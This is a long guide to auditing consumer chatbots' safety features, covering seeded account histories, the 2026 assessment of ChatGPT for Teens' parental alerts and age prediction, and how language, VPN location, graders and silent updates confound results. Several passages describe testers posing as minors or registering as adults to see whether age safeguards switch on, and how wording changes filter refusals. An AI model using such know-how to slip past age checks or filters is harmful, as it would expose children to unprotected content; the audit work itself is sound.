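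The auditor also has to choose between stating the persona and letting the assistant infer it. "I'm 13 and I have a biology test" gives every Maya account the same fact. Mentions of homework and a strict bedtime are more typical of what a teenager would write, but the assistant may remember an age for one account and only an interest in cells for another. Stated facts are better for testing whether an assistant reacts to age, and inferred ones are better for estimating what responses teenagers receive. In either case, she should avoid telling the assistant to remember anything, because few memories in real accounts are created that way.

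The same script can create a memory on one product but not on another. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, and it never stores financial account numbers. A voter persona may therefore leave no political memory unless the auditor switches on an optional setting. She needs that setting to test what such a memory does, but the default to describe typical users. Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when its memory is on. Google says that users under 18 cannot use its saved-information feature, so the auditor could enter Ruth's details there but not Maya's.

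### The neutral history

A seeded account differs from an empty one in what its conversations contain and in having been used at all. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that both can change the answers. To separate the two effects, the auditor needs a third kind of account, with an equally long history on neutral topics such as how tides work or how to convert cups to grams.

This history should have the same number of conversations, at the same times of day and with messages of similar length. It should reveal nothing about the user, and Maya's and Ruth's accounts should receive the same script. Even topics that seem neutral can give hints about the user. Tax questions suggest an adult and questions about fractions suggest a child, so the auditor should choose questions that either might ask. She can't control the assistant's replies, but she can compare their total length across accounts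 and report any large difference.

### Two personas with three histories

An auditor could test ChatGPT with two personas, Maya and Ruth, using birth dates that make Maya 13 and Ruth 40. For each persona, some accounts have no history, some have a neutral history and some have a history typical of that persona. This gives six groups, so the auditor needs 24 accounts to have four in each. The right number depends on how much the answers vary between identical accounts.

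She opens all the accounts on the same day, with the same plan, memory version and settings. Over the next 14 days, she seeds the 16 accounts that need a history and leaves the other eight unused, so they are all the same age when testing begins. She also plants a harmless fact in each of four spare accounts, one for each seeded group. On day 15 she sends no messages, to give the assistant time to update its memory. On day 16 she uses the spare accounts to check that a temporary chat in Personalized mode can retrieve the fact.

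On day 17, she asks 20 questions in each of the 24 accounts, using a new Personalized temporary chat for each question. She uses the same mode for the accounts without a history. This gives 480 answers without adding to any account's memory. She still randomises the order, because safety summaries could carry over. At the end, she repeats a few questions in regular chats to check whether the temporary mode changed the answers.

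Suppose the shares of unsafe answers are as follows.

| History | Maya | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% |
| Neutral | 26% | 36% |
| Typical of the persona | 40% | 38% |

If these differences are larger than the variation between identical accounts, the auditor can separate several effects.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| Maya none − Ruth none | Birth date in an unused account | −10 |
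| Maya neutral − Maya none | Having used the account, whatever the topic | +6 |
| Maya neutral − Ruth neutral | Birth date in a used account | −10 |
| Maya typical − Maya neutral | The content of Maya's history | +14 |
| Maya typical − Ruth typical | Birth date and typical history together | +2 |

An auditor who tested only unused accounts would have reported that the chatbot protects 13-year-olds better than adults. In this example, that advantage disappears once each account has a typical history. An auditor who compared only Maya's empty and typical accounts would have found a 20-point rise and attributed all of it to what she had said, although 6 points came from the account having been used.

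The design does not show whether Maya's conversations would have the same effect in an adult's account. To find out, the auditor would need two more groups, one with Maya's history under Ruth's birth date and one with the reverse.

### Costs and providers' terms

Seeding the accounts, including the four spares, takes 560 conversations and 2,240 messages. At five minutes per conversation, that is about 47 hours of work before the first test question. If about a quarter of sign-ups fail, as they did for Morosini and colleagues, the auditor needs to attempt about 38 sign-ups to get 28 accounts.

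Without the Personalized mode, asking each question in a separate account would take 480 accounts, 320 of them seeded. Claude's memory-off chats can't replace this mode because they neither read memory nor add to it. Gemini's temporary chats can't replace it either if they still lack personalised responses. On those products, the auditor may have to give each account a short random sequence of questions and accept some contamination.

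Software could send the seeding messages, but a provider's terms may prohibit automated use. Usage limits would also slow it down. Wang and colleagues paused for two hours whenever they reached one. Typing the messages by hand avoids automation, but using a false name or birth date may still break the terms. An auditor should read the current terms for each product and country, and get legal and ethical advice, before opening accounts for invented people.

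Account closures can also bias the result. If a provider closes several of Maya's accounts or demands identification for them, but does neither for Ruth's, Maya's remaining accounts may be the ones that looked least like a child's. The auditor should seed extra accounts in every group and report how many she lost from each group and at what stage.

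## Account age and account history: the 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

Building an account history takes weeks, so an auditor short of time may open a new account and test it the same day. Some safeguards may not yet work on an account that is only an hour old. Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagree about whether this problem spoiled part of the October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched on 18 August for users aged 13 to 17.

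The dispute involves several properties of an account that are easy to mix up. Its registered age is the age the user gave at sign-up, while its account age is the time since the user opened it. Its history is what the user has done with it. An activation delay is the time a feature takes to start working after it is switched on. Maya's account could be registered to a 13-year-old, be two weeks old, have no history and have been linked to a parent's account for ten minutes.

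### Conversations that produced no alert

A parent who links their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can receive safety alerts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software flags messages that suggest serious self-harm, and trained reviewers then look for signs of acute distress. If they find any, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or push notification. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families, who says the company aims to alert parents within an hour of the message.

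Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested how much a teenager has to say before an alert goes out. Its testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with teenage registered ages and no history. They linked each account to a parent's before the conversation and kept the default settings. They used four personas in crisis, one over suicide, one over self-harm and two over eating disorders. Each persona talked to ChatGPT for under 5, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, and two also talked for 60 minutes. Every conversation included explicit disclosures.

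The Indian Express article *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports a total of 607 prompts. If each combination of persona and duration had its own account, there were 18 accounts, with an average of about 34 prompts each. None of the accounts produced an alert.

The institute received four alerts in its other tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old, and received two alerts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of these prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another linked account, also registered to a 13-year-old, and again received two alerts. Of these prompts, 251 called for a crisis resource.

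Some press coverage merged the tests on new accounts with those on longer-used ones. The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes the conversations on new accounts and then says that "only a handful of alerts" followed, although all four alerts came from the longer-used accounts.

The institute infers from this contrast that alerts depend on an account's history, not on the severity of what a teenager says. It adds that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months, but only for homework and games, may be no better protected than a new user. The institute did not test this claim, because none of the accounts it describes had a long, ordinary history followed by a first crisis.

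### The three-hour objection

When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before the parent can receive alerts. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It published this in an editorial note and stood by its interpretation.

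OpenAI then told Marketplace that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active, in which case the tests "would not establish whether parental safety notifications work as designed". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the company attributed the delay to security and scale. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical issue might have held up alerts.

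According to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, the institute's director, Tom Siegel, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and had still produced nothing.

In early August, OpenAI's help page said that alerts were on by default and mentioned no waiting time, so the testers could not have learned of the delay there. The newer version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent.

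OpenAI's objection is sound for accounts the testers had only just linked. No conversation lasted more than an hour, so a tester who linked an account and started immediately would have finished well before alerts could work. But the objection doesn't apply to accounts linked earlier. In its note, the institute doesn't say how many of these there were, or whether the three hours had passed before the conversation started or only by some later time, so nobody outside the institute can tell how much of the experiment is still valid.

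### What else differed between the accounts

Even if every new account had been linked for a week, the comparison would not isolate the effect of account history, because the two groups differed in several other ways.

| | New accounts | Longer-used account, before launch | Longer-used account, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan | Free | Plus | Paid |
| Registered age | 13 to 17 | 13 | 13 |
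| Time since linking | Under three hours for some, longer for others | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prompts | 607 across all accounts | 990 | 450 |
| Content | One escalating crisis per conversation | 13 clinical conditions | Many clinical conditions |
| Testing period | 25 August to 28 September | 13 July to 17 August | 25 August to 28 September |

Every account that produced an alert was paid and every new account was free, so the test cannot rule out a difference in alerts between paid and free plans. OpenAI's help page mentions no such difference.

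The longer-used accounts also had more chances to produce an alert. They produced four alerts from 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource, or about one in 200. At that rate, 607 prompts would produce three alerts on average, with about a 5% chance of none. If only a third of the 607 came from accounts with active alerts, the average would be one alert, with about a 36% chance of none. This calculation is crude because it treats each prompt as a separate chance. It also probably understates the rate for suicide and self-harm, since many of the 792 prompts concerned conditions for which OpenAI promises no alerts. Still, the number of prompts could explain part of the contrast even if account history had no effect.

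The testing period matters because OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), but did not start sending them until 10 September. Two of the four personas had eating disorders, and their conversations before 10 September could not have triggered these alerts. At least one of their conversations probably took place later, because a screenshot from a free, linked account registered to a 16-year-old is dated 17 September.

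The timing of the four alerts also fits poorly with the idea that an account needs weeks of crisis conversations before it triggers an alert. One of the pre-launch alerts arrived three hours after the account's first crisis disclosure. If the testers had linked that account just before they started, an activation delay would produce the same timing. The first post-launch alert is dated 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, and the second is dated 11 September, the day after eating-disorder alerts went live. Both arrived within an hour of testing on their topics. Earlier conversations may still have contributed, perhaps because reviewers can see them, but the dates are at least as consistent with a feature that had recently become active.

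The second pre-launch alert arrived three days after the first crisis disclosure. The alerts did not identify the conversations that triggered them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the one-hour target. OpenAI may have taken three days to act on the first disclosure, which would be a serious failure, or it may have acted within minutes on a later one.

### What zero alerts can prove

An account is informative about alerts only if it could have produced one. It must have been linked for long enough, and OpenAI must already have been sending alerts on the topic. Suppose that 12 of the institute's new accounts meet these conditions and that the true alert rate for such accounts is *p*. The chance that none of the 12 produces an alert is (1 − *p*)¹². The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

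*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

Zero alerts from 12 accounts are compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 22%. That limit rises quickly with fewer informative accounts.

| Informative accounts, none with an alert | 95% upper limit on the alert rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |

These limits assume that the accounts are independent. The institute's accounts were not fully independent, because several shared each persona. If ChatGPT's software missed one conversation with a persona, it may have missed the others for the same reason. In the worst case, the four personas count as four observations, and the upper limit is 53%.

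Even so, the institute's practical conclusion that parents can't count on an alert when a teenager first discloses a crisis holds if about five of its accounts were informative. If OpenAI's system caught 90% of such conversations, the chance that five independent accounts would all produce no alert would be 1 in 100,000. But five accounts are too few to distinguish a system that never sends alerts for new accounts from one that sends them 40% of the time, and the institute's inference about history requires that distinction.

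If no account was informative, the experiment shows only that a parent may receive no alert in the first few hours after linking. That still matters because parents may link the accounts on a night when they are already worried, and they had no warning of the delay until OpenAI changed its help page.

### A test that would separate the explanations

To find out whether linking time, ordinary use or earlier crisis conversations make the difference, an auditor needs accounts that differ in only one of these at a time. She could open 48 accounts on the same day, all with the same registered age, and divide them into four groups of 12, each split evenly between the free plan and a paid one.

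She leaves two groups unused for two weeks, gives the third an ordinary history of homework and hobbies, and gives the fourth a history that includes distressing topics. She links three of the groups to parents' accounts on the first day, and links the other, one of the unused groups, ten minutes before the test. Every account then receives the same crisis script on the same day, and the explanations predict different results.

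| Group | If only the activation delay matters | If an account needs some history | If it needs a history of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused, just linked | No alerts | No alerts | No alerts |
| Unused, linked for two weeks | Alerts | No alerts | No alerts |
| Ordinary history, linked for two weeks | Alerts | Alerts | No alerts |
| Distressing history, linked for two weeks | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |

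If alerts depend on the plan, they will come mainly from the paid half of each group. With 12 accounts in a group, five alerts in one group and none in another would be hard to attribute to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04). The third group also tests the institute's claim about teenagers who have used ChatGPT for months without mentioning a crisis, though with only two weeks of use instead of months.

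The auditor should keep checking the parents' accounts for at least a week, since one of the institute's alerts came three days after the first disclosure. She also needs to record any alert that arrives while she is building the distressing histories. After the launch, the institute received only one alert per topic, even as testing on those topics continued. An account that has already produced an alert might therefore not produce another during the test, and the auditor would wrongly count this as a failure.

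OpenAI's trained reviewers read flagged conversations before an alert goes out, so 48 convincing scripts could take up time that real teenagers need. Most audits do not carry this risk. The auditor could get OpenAI's agreement to the test in advance without disclosing the account names or the date. If OpenAI refuses, she should use only as many accounts as she needs to answer the question.

### Accounts registered as 19

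The institute also tested what happens when a young teenager signs up as an adult. OpenAI's age prediction is supposed to move such an account to the teen version.

The testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and posed as much younger users. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts (982, according to The Indian Express) in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned middle-school homework, puberty, summer camps and needing their parents' permission. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

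The model that writes a reply can use an age mentioned in the conversation even if the account's age category stays the same. The institute warns that parents may see replies suited to a 13-year-old and assume that the teen protections are on. An auditor could make the same mistake. She can avoid it by checking the category under Age in the account settings and looking for the email that OpenAI says it sends when a prediction moves an account.

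The test is strong evidence that someone who registers as 19 and says she is 13 can keep using the adult version for a week. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which says the company defaults to a safer experience when it is not confident about a user's age. But the test is much weaker evidence about how often the system eventually identifies teenagers. The system switches whole accounts to the teen version, so the number of accounts tested matters more than the 982 prompts. If the test used five accounts, up to 45% of similar accounts could still be switched within a week.

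Results from a week-old account may also not apply to a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months. The prediction model's signals include account age and usage patterns over time, and a week covers only five school days and one weekend, too little to show much of a pattern. The testers' use was also unusual. They sent about 140 prompts a day across the accounts, while OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. All the accounts started with a registered age of 19, which the model may treat as evidence that the user is an adult.

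More months of use would give the model more evidence but would not necessarily make a switch more likely. ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, so someone who followed them when opening an account three years ago is now at least 16. Account age could therefore raise the predicted age as well as lower it. OpenAI has not published how it weighs the signals, so an auditor can't adjust the week-long result to fit an account used for longer.

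A better test would use the accounts at a realistic pace for several months, alongside a second set, also registered to 19-year-olds, that the auditor uses as a 19-year-old would. If only the accounts with younger behaviour switch, the system is responding to that behaviour. If both sets switch, it may be reacting to account age or to something unusual about test accounts.

The institute also compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds with those registered to 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. Before the launch, however, the 13-year-olds' accounts were linked to parents and the 17-year-olds' were not, so linking varied along with registered age. An auditor would need linked and unlinked accounts at both ages to isolate the effect of registered age.

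### Safeguards that start late

Safeguards other than OpenAI's parental controls can also take time to start working, and delays were a known problem before this assessment. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier controls with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025 and found delayed enforcement. OpenAI's pages and the institute's assessment now describe several different delays.

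| Event | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Parent and teenager link accounts | Alerts can start after about three hours |
| Parent changes a setting | Some changes apply only to new conversations |
| User proves they are an adult | Teen protections may take up to an hour to disappear |
| OpenAI announces eating-disorder alerts | They went live 23 days later |
| OpenAI adds alerts about temporary suspensions over violence | They reach accounts gradually |

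An auditor who starts too early may test an account that doesn't yet have the protections she is judging, and one who changes a setting mid-chat may still see the old behaviour. For most claims about regular users, she should link the accounts and set the controls at least a day before testing, then start every test in a new chat. For claims about a family's first evening with the controls, she should test immediately and report those accounts separately.

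She also needs to record when she opened each account, when the link was accepted, when she sent the first and last crisis messages, and when any alert arrived. With those five times, the institute could have told OpenAI in its reply how many accounts were informative, instead of writing "some" and "several".

It also helps to run a positive control, an account that the auditor has good reason to expect will produce an alert. If it produces one and the new accounts produce none on the same day, a general technical fault is an unlikely explanation. The institute's two post-launch alerts partly serve this purpose, because they show that alerts worked for at least one account on 28 August and 11 September. But OpenAI could still have had a fault on the days the testers used the new accounts.

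### Asking the provider before and after

Common Sense Media asks a company for information before testing its product and shares its findings with the company before publication, but the company has no right to approve them. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen mode's features were fully launched. That question was too general, because a fully launched feature can still be inactive on an account that a tester linked ten minutes ago.

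More specific questions would have been harder to answer with a simple yes. How long after linking can the first alert go out? Which topics, plans and parts of the app do alerts cover on this date? How long does human review take at weekends? Does an earlier alert prevent another one? A provider may refuse to explain what triggers an alert because users could exploit the answer, but it has less reason to withhold a waiting time.

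The institute learned of the activation delay by showing OpenAI the draft, so it could respond before readers saw the results. But testing was already over by then, as Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) also reports. The institute could either re-examine its old accounts or run the experiment again, and it published a re-examination. If there was one account for each combination of persona and duration, the conversations took a little over eight hours in total. Repeating them on accounts linked a day in advance would probably have delayed publication by less than a week and removed OpenAI's main objection.

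The Los Angeles Times reports that the institute tied the alert and age results to requirements of Adam's Law, a California law that takes effect in July 2027 and that Common Sense Media sponsored. OpenAI endorsed the law and, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), also helps fund Common Sense Media. Because both sides have interests at stake, it would be more useful for them to exchange detailed records than statements.

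Along with the draft, an auditor can send the provider a list of her test accounts and the time of each conversation. She should send the list only after the last test, so that the provider can't treat those accounts differently. The provider can then check for each account whether alerts were active, whether the software flagged the conversation and what the reviewer decided. OpenAI said that most of the testing "may have" finished too early. With such a list, OpenAI could have said which accounts were tested too early, and the institute could have reported the results for the rest.

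## Language, region and network location

Even after every safeguard has started working, an auditor can get different answers by writing in another language or connecting from another country. Suppose she compares two invented 13-year-olds, asking Camille's questions in French on a computer in Paris and Amy's in English on a computer in San Francisco. If Camille gets more unsafe advice, the cause could be any of the differences between the two set-ups: prompt language, interface language, network address, time zone, or account country if the auditor registered each account locally. The comparison alone therefore can't show that the chatbot protects French children less well.

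The table separates the signals that make up locale. A VPN (virtual private network) sends an internet connection through a server elsewhere, so the user appears to be there.

| Signal | What it can change | Where the auditor sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | Quality of the answer, refusals, sources, the country whose rules the answer assumes | Her messages |
| Interface language | Menus and warnings, and possibly the hidden instructions | App, browser and device settings |
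| Account country | Features, plans and legal restrictions | Sign-up and billing details |
| Network address | Access to the service, search results, local recommendations | Her connection or a VPN |
| Device time zone | The local time the model receives | Device settings |
| Stated place | Laws, prices and crisis numbers in the answer | Her messages, or the account's memory |

Researchers have mostly studied prompt language and, to a lesser extent, network address. There is little evidence about the other signals. ChatGPT can evidently receive some of them, since the profile Willison extracted from his account included his country and local hour.

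### Changing only the prompt language

For *(S)elected Moderation*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested a filter in July 2024 that Microsoft had recently added to its Copilot chatbot. The filter blocked questions about elections and returned a stock message instead. The researchers wrote 50 questions about the European Parliament election and 50 about the US presidential election, translated them into nine other languages, and asked each one twice. They used Dutch network addresses throughout, so location can't explain the differences between languages.

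| Prompt language | EU questions blocked | US questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| Romanian | Under 30% | 64% |

Some of these differences may come from word choice. When Romano and colleagues varied the term for "EU" in a smaller set of questions, Copilot blocked 81% of those with "European parliamentary" and 62% of those with "Euro". "European Union" was among the terms most likely to trigger the filter in Polish and among the least likely in German and Romanian. A translator's choice between equally correct terms could therefore have changed a language's score.

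Refusals can protect users from wrong answers, so a high refusal rate is not necessarily bad. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, Copilot refused election questions in English in June 2024 but still gave incorrect or partly incorrect answers in other languages. The filter behind the English refusals was supposed to prevent such errors.

The language gap was specific to Copilot and to one period. Google's Gemini blocked 98 of 100 election questions in five languages, and ChatGPT had no comparable filter. When Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues retested Copilot in October (*DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, 2025), its blocking rate had fallen since July from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was roughly 30% in all four languages they tried. In July, Copilot had blocked under 30% of the EU questions in Dutch. An auditor who tested Dutch in July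 and English in October would therefore have found almost no gap, although there was a large one in July. Testing all languages on the same day would avoid this error.

An API test would also have missed the filter. Gemini's web version refused all ten of the team's earlier campaign questions, while none of the Gemini or OpenAI models refused them through the API.

Prompt language can also affect which country's rules a model describes. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin Chinese, without naming a country. With no added instructions, the four models from US developers assumed Chinese rules in 42.9% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 0.4% of their answers to English prompts. They assumed US rules in 29.2% of their answers to English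 prompts, and most of the other answers to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general.

When told to give a single answer, the seven models together assumed US rules for 74.5% of English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of Chinese prompts. Many auditors ask for short answers that are easy to score, and this instruction could make a locale effect look larger than it is in ordinary use.

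Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated the effect of language. The translated wording may differ in ways they did not notice, and providers may add hidden instructions for particular regions. They also used bare topics, whereas a real user would often mention a city, an employer or a public agency.

### Changing language, country and graders together

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news in 14 languages, using the free versions with default settings. Journalists at each broadcaster then graded the answers in their own language, 2,709 in all.

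45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, such as a factual error or a missing source. The rate ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of answers (one broadcaster supplied two). With about 120 answers in a set, chance alone would usually move a rate of 45% by up to nine points in either direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole range. But language, country, graders and prompt all changed from one set to the next, since every question began with a request to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. EBU and BBC say they did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

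The EBU and BBC give an example of different users receiving different facts, but the two tests they compare differed in assistant, language, country and the news source named in the prompt. Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, and it answered that he had started one aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico. The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity the same question in Dutch, and it answered that the main target was the European Union. Asking for Canadian reporting could easily be enough to produce an answer about Canada.

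Finland's Yle came closest to changing only the language, because it ran the questions in both Finnish and Swedish. But graders still had to judge answers in two languages, and a difference in their strictness could look like a difference between the chatbots' answers.

### Crossing languages with network locations

To separate language from location, an auditor has to send prompts in every language from every location. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They compiled 1,118 sensitive questions and statements and used VPNs to send a selection of them, in 13 languages, from 12 countries to eight models' APIs. For example, they sent German and Zulu prompts from both Germany and South Africa. They also ran several models on their own servers. They counted a reply as moderated if the model refused or avoided the issue, for example by changing the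 subject.

Averaged over all locations, the models moderated 33.8% of Zulu prompts, 27.6% of German prompts and 22.4% of Portuguese prompts. The paper's abstract uses some of these results to illustrate "geographic variation", but they show differences by prompt language, not location. The translations may also have contributed to the gap, since the researchers used DeepL for German and Portuguese but Google Translate for Zulu.

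Russia had the highest moderation rate of any location, 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest regulation, culture or infrastructure as possible reasons. A simpler explanation is that only three of the eight models were available there, because OpenAI and Google did not serve Russian addresses. Those three included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate in the study (38.4%), but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6%). The Russian average could therefore be high even if no model treated Russian addresses differently. A fair comparison between two countries would use only the models available in both.

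Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of prompts about German politics when they came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. This is better, though not conclusive, evidence that location matters. The researchers sent each prompt only once per location. They also drew up to half of the statements on each topic at random, so the Indian and Brazilian sets may have differed. They would need to repeat identical prompts from India and Brazil to rule out these explanations.

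The study used only APIs, so it also can't show what people in those countries see in an app, where the account's country and local features may matter.

### Separating Camille's language from her location

The auditor can apply the same idea to Camille and Amy with four groups of accounts. She registers all of them in one country with the same birth date, plan and interface language, turns memory off, and never mentions a place. She connects half of the accounts from Paris and half from San Francisco, and sets the device's time zone to match. In each city, she asks half of the accounts the questions in French and half in English. Suppose the shares of unsafe answers are as follows.

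| | Paris | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| French prompts | 24% | 22% |
| English prompts | 14% | 12% |

Camille's original set-up (top-left cell) and Amy's (bottom-right cell) differ by 12 points. Changing the language makes a 10-point difference in either city, and changing the city makes a 2-point difference in either language, so most of the gap comes from the language. The auditor could have found this only by testing French in San Francisco and English in Paris.

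The two signals may also work only in combination. If the top-left cell were 24% and the other three were all 12%, changing either signal would remove the whole gap. This could happen if the provider had released a faulty French filter only in France. The auditor can check for such a combined effect, called an interaction, by subtracting one language effect from the other:

*(French in Paris − English in Paris) − (French in San Francisco − English in San Francisco)*

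The result is zero for the figures in the table and 12 points in the second case. When the result is far from zero, she should report all four cells, because an average language effect would not be accurate for either city.

The same four groups can show which signal determines the crisis number a chatbot gives. France's suicide prevention line is 3114 and the American one is 988. If the chatbot gives 3114 to someone who writes in French from San Francisco, it is choosing by language, and the user gets a number that is unlikely to work from an American phone.

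In this design, "location" means the network address and time zone together. To separate them, the auditor would need more accounts that connect from San Francisco with the device still on Paris time. She can test account country or interface language in the same way, but each added signal with two settings doubles the number of groups. Crossing five signals would take 32 groups, so she should cross the two she most suspects and hold the others fixed.

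### Which combinations resemble real users

The mixed groups may look artificial, but many people live with such combinations.

| User | Prompt language | Account country | Network address | Time zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris resident | French | France | Paris | Paris |
| French tourist in San Francisco | French | France | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| French migrant who signed up in San Francisco | French or English | United States | San Francisco | San Francisco |
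| American student in Paris for a term | English | United States | Paris | Paris |
| Paris resident using an American VPN | French | France | San Francisco | Paris |

A French tourist's phone may keep a French network address abroad, because many mobile operators route roaming data through the home country. Migrants may switch languages by topic, for example using English for work and French for health or family matters. An auditor representing migrants should find out which language they use for the topic she is testing.

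As the last row shows, an auditor who changes only the VPN creates an account that resembles a VPN user in Paris, not a resident of San Francisco. To describe ordinary residents of each city, all the signals should agree. An auditor estimating a rate should include mixed combinations only in proportion to the people who have them, but she can assign equal numbers of accounts to each combination when she is looking for a cause.

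### Checking the connection and the clock

Many customers share a VPN server's address, and the server is often in a data centre. A chatbot provider may respond to such an address with extra verification, lower limits or a block that a local resident would not face. VPN companies also sometimes misreport where their servers are. Lipphardt and colleagues checked their servers' locations with IPinfo, a database that matches network addresses to places. An auditor should do this before and after every session, since a VPN connection can drop or switch servers partway through.

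The provider may use a different database, so she should also ask the chatbot for nearby pharmacies from a spare account with web search on. If it suggests pharmacies in London, where she is, some other signal is revealing her location. The browser's location permission is the first thing to check.

She can measure the VPN's effect by asking the same questions twice from London, once directly and once through a London VPN server. If the answers differ by more than the noise floor, the VPN is a confound even when its server is in the right city. She can then ask colleagues in Paris and San Francisco to repeat a sample of the questions on their home connections.

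A VPN doesn't change the device's clock, so the auditor should set the time zone by hand and confirm it on a web page that displays the time zone the browser reports. If she runs a San Francisco account from London between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., the messages arrive between 1 and 9 a.m. San Francisco time. OpenAI's age prediction uses the times of day when an account is active, so this could affect the account's age category. If she needs to ask questions from Paris and San Francisco simultaneously, she could do so at 5 p.m. in Paris, which is usually 8 a.m. in San Francisco. A 13-year-old could plausibly be online at both times.

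### Checking the translation

A translation can keep the meaning of a question and still change the persona. French speakers choose between the informal *tu* and the formal *vous*, and Camille may seem older than Amy if the French question uses *vous*. Translating the French back into English would reveal a wrong dose or a missing word but not this difference in tone, so a native speaker should judge whether a 13-year-old would write the sentence.

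Romano et al. and Lipphardt et al. both had native speakers check machine translations. But Copilot's reaction to "Euro" and "European parliamentary" shows that even good translations can trigger a filter at different rates. To measure this, the auditor can have two people translate each question independently and test both versions. If one French version gets unsafe advice on 24% of the questions and the other on 15%, wording alone can produce a 9-point difference, so a 10-point gap between French and English would be weak evidence of a language effect. The auditor can also write a second English version, because the original is only one of many wordings an English speaker might use.

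Some questions have no exact equivalent in another language or country. A question about eighth grade needs the French school year for pupils of the same age, and one about an American medicine may need a different brand. The auditor should mark such questions and check whether the result changes without them.

### Checking the graders

French and English graders may apply the same rules with different strictness. The EBU and BBC tried to prevent this with shared briefings, worked examples and central checks, but they still list differences in grading among the possible reasons why results varied between broadcasters.

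An auditor can compare how strict French and English graders are by taking 40 answers, half written in French and half in English, and translating each into the other language. French graders score all 40 in French and English graders score all 40 in English, without knowing which are translations. If the French graders mark 18 as unsafe and the English graders mark 12, the groups differ by 15 percentage points on the same content, more than the 12-point gap between Camille and Amy. Bilingual graders who score both languages are a good alternative, though they may also be stricter in one of them.

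Wang and Suresh had one bilingual grader label all 2,520 answers. A second grader relabelled 150 of them and gave the same label in 83% of cases. They avoided language-model graders because a model might share the assumptions about countries they were trying to measure. An auditor comparing languages should report the graders' agreement for each language, since a good overall figure can hide poor agreement in one of them.

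Language-model graders are hard to avoid with hundreds of thousands of replies, but their results can differ widely. Lipphardt and colleagues' trained classifier labeled 54% of replies evasive, while Gemini labeled 16% and ChatGPT 17%. Two people reviewed more than 12,000 classifications and judged the trained classifier accurate in 91% of cases. A grader that misses slightly more evasive answers in Zulu than in German could create or hide a gap between the languages. An auditor who uses such a grader should have people label a sample in every language and compare the grader's error rates across languages before comparing the chatbot's answers.

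## Model updates, routing and split tests during an audit

An auditor can match Maya's and Ruth's memory, language and location and still compare two different chatbots, because the provider may change the product between their answers. A change can affect every account from a certain date, only certain accounts, or a single message, and the model name in the menu can stay the same throughout.

| Change | Who gets it | What the auditor may notice |
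|---|---|---|
| New model under an old name | Everyone, once the release is complete | Answers on many topics change from one date |
| New instructions or filters | Everyone, or one age group, plan or region | Refusals, warnings or style change, often on particular topics |
| Routing to another model | Individual messages | The tone shifts partway through a conversation |
| Split test | Some accounts or sessions | Identical accounts get different answers on the same day |

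Either of the first two kinds of change is a silent update if the provider doesn't announce it or the product's name doesn't show it. The signs in the last column overlap, so an auditor can rarely identify the change from the answers alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

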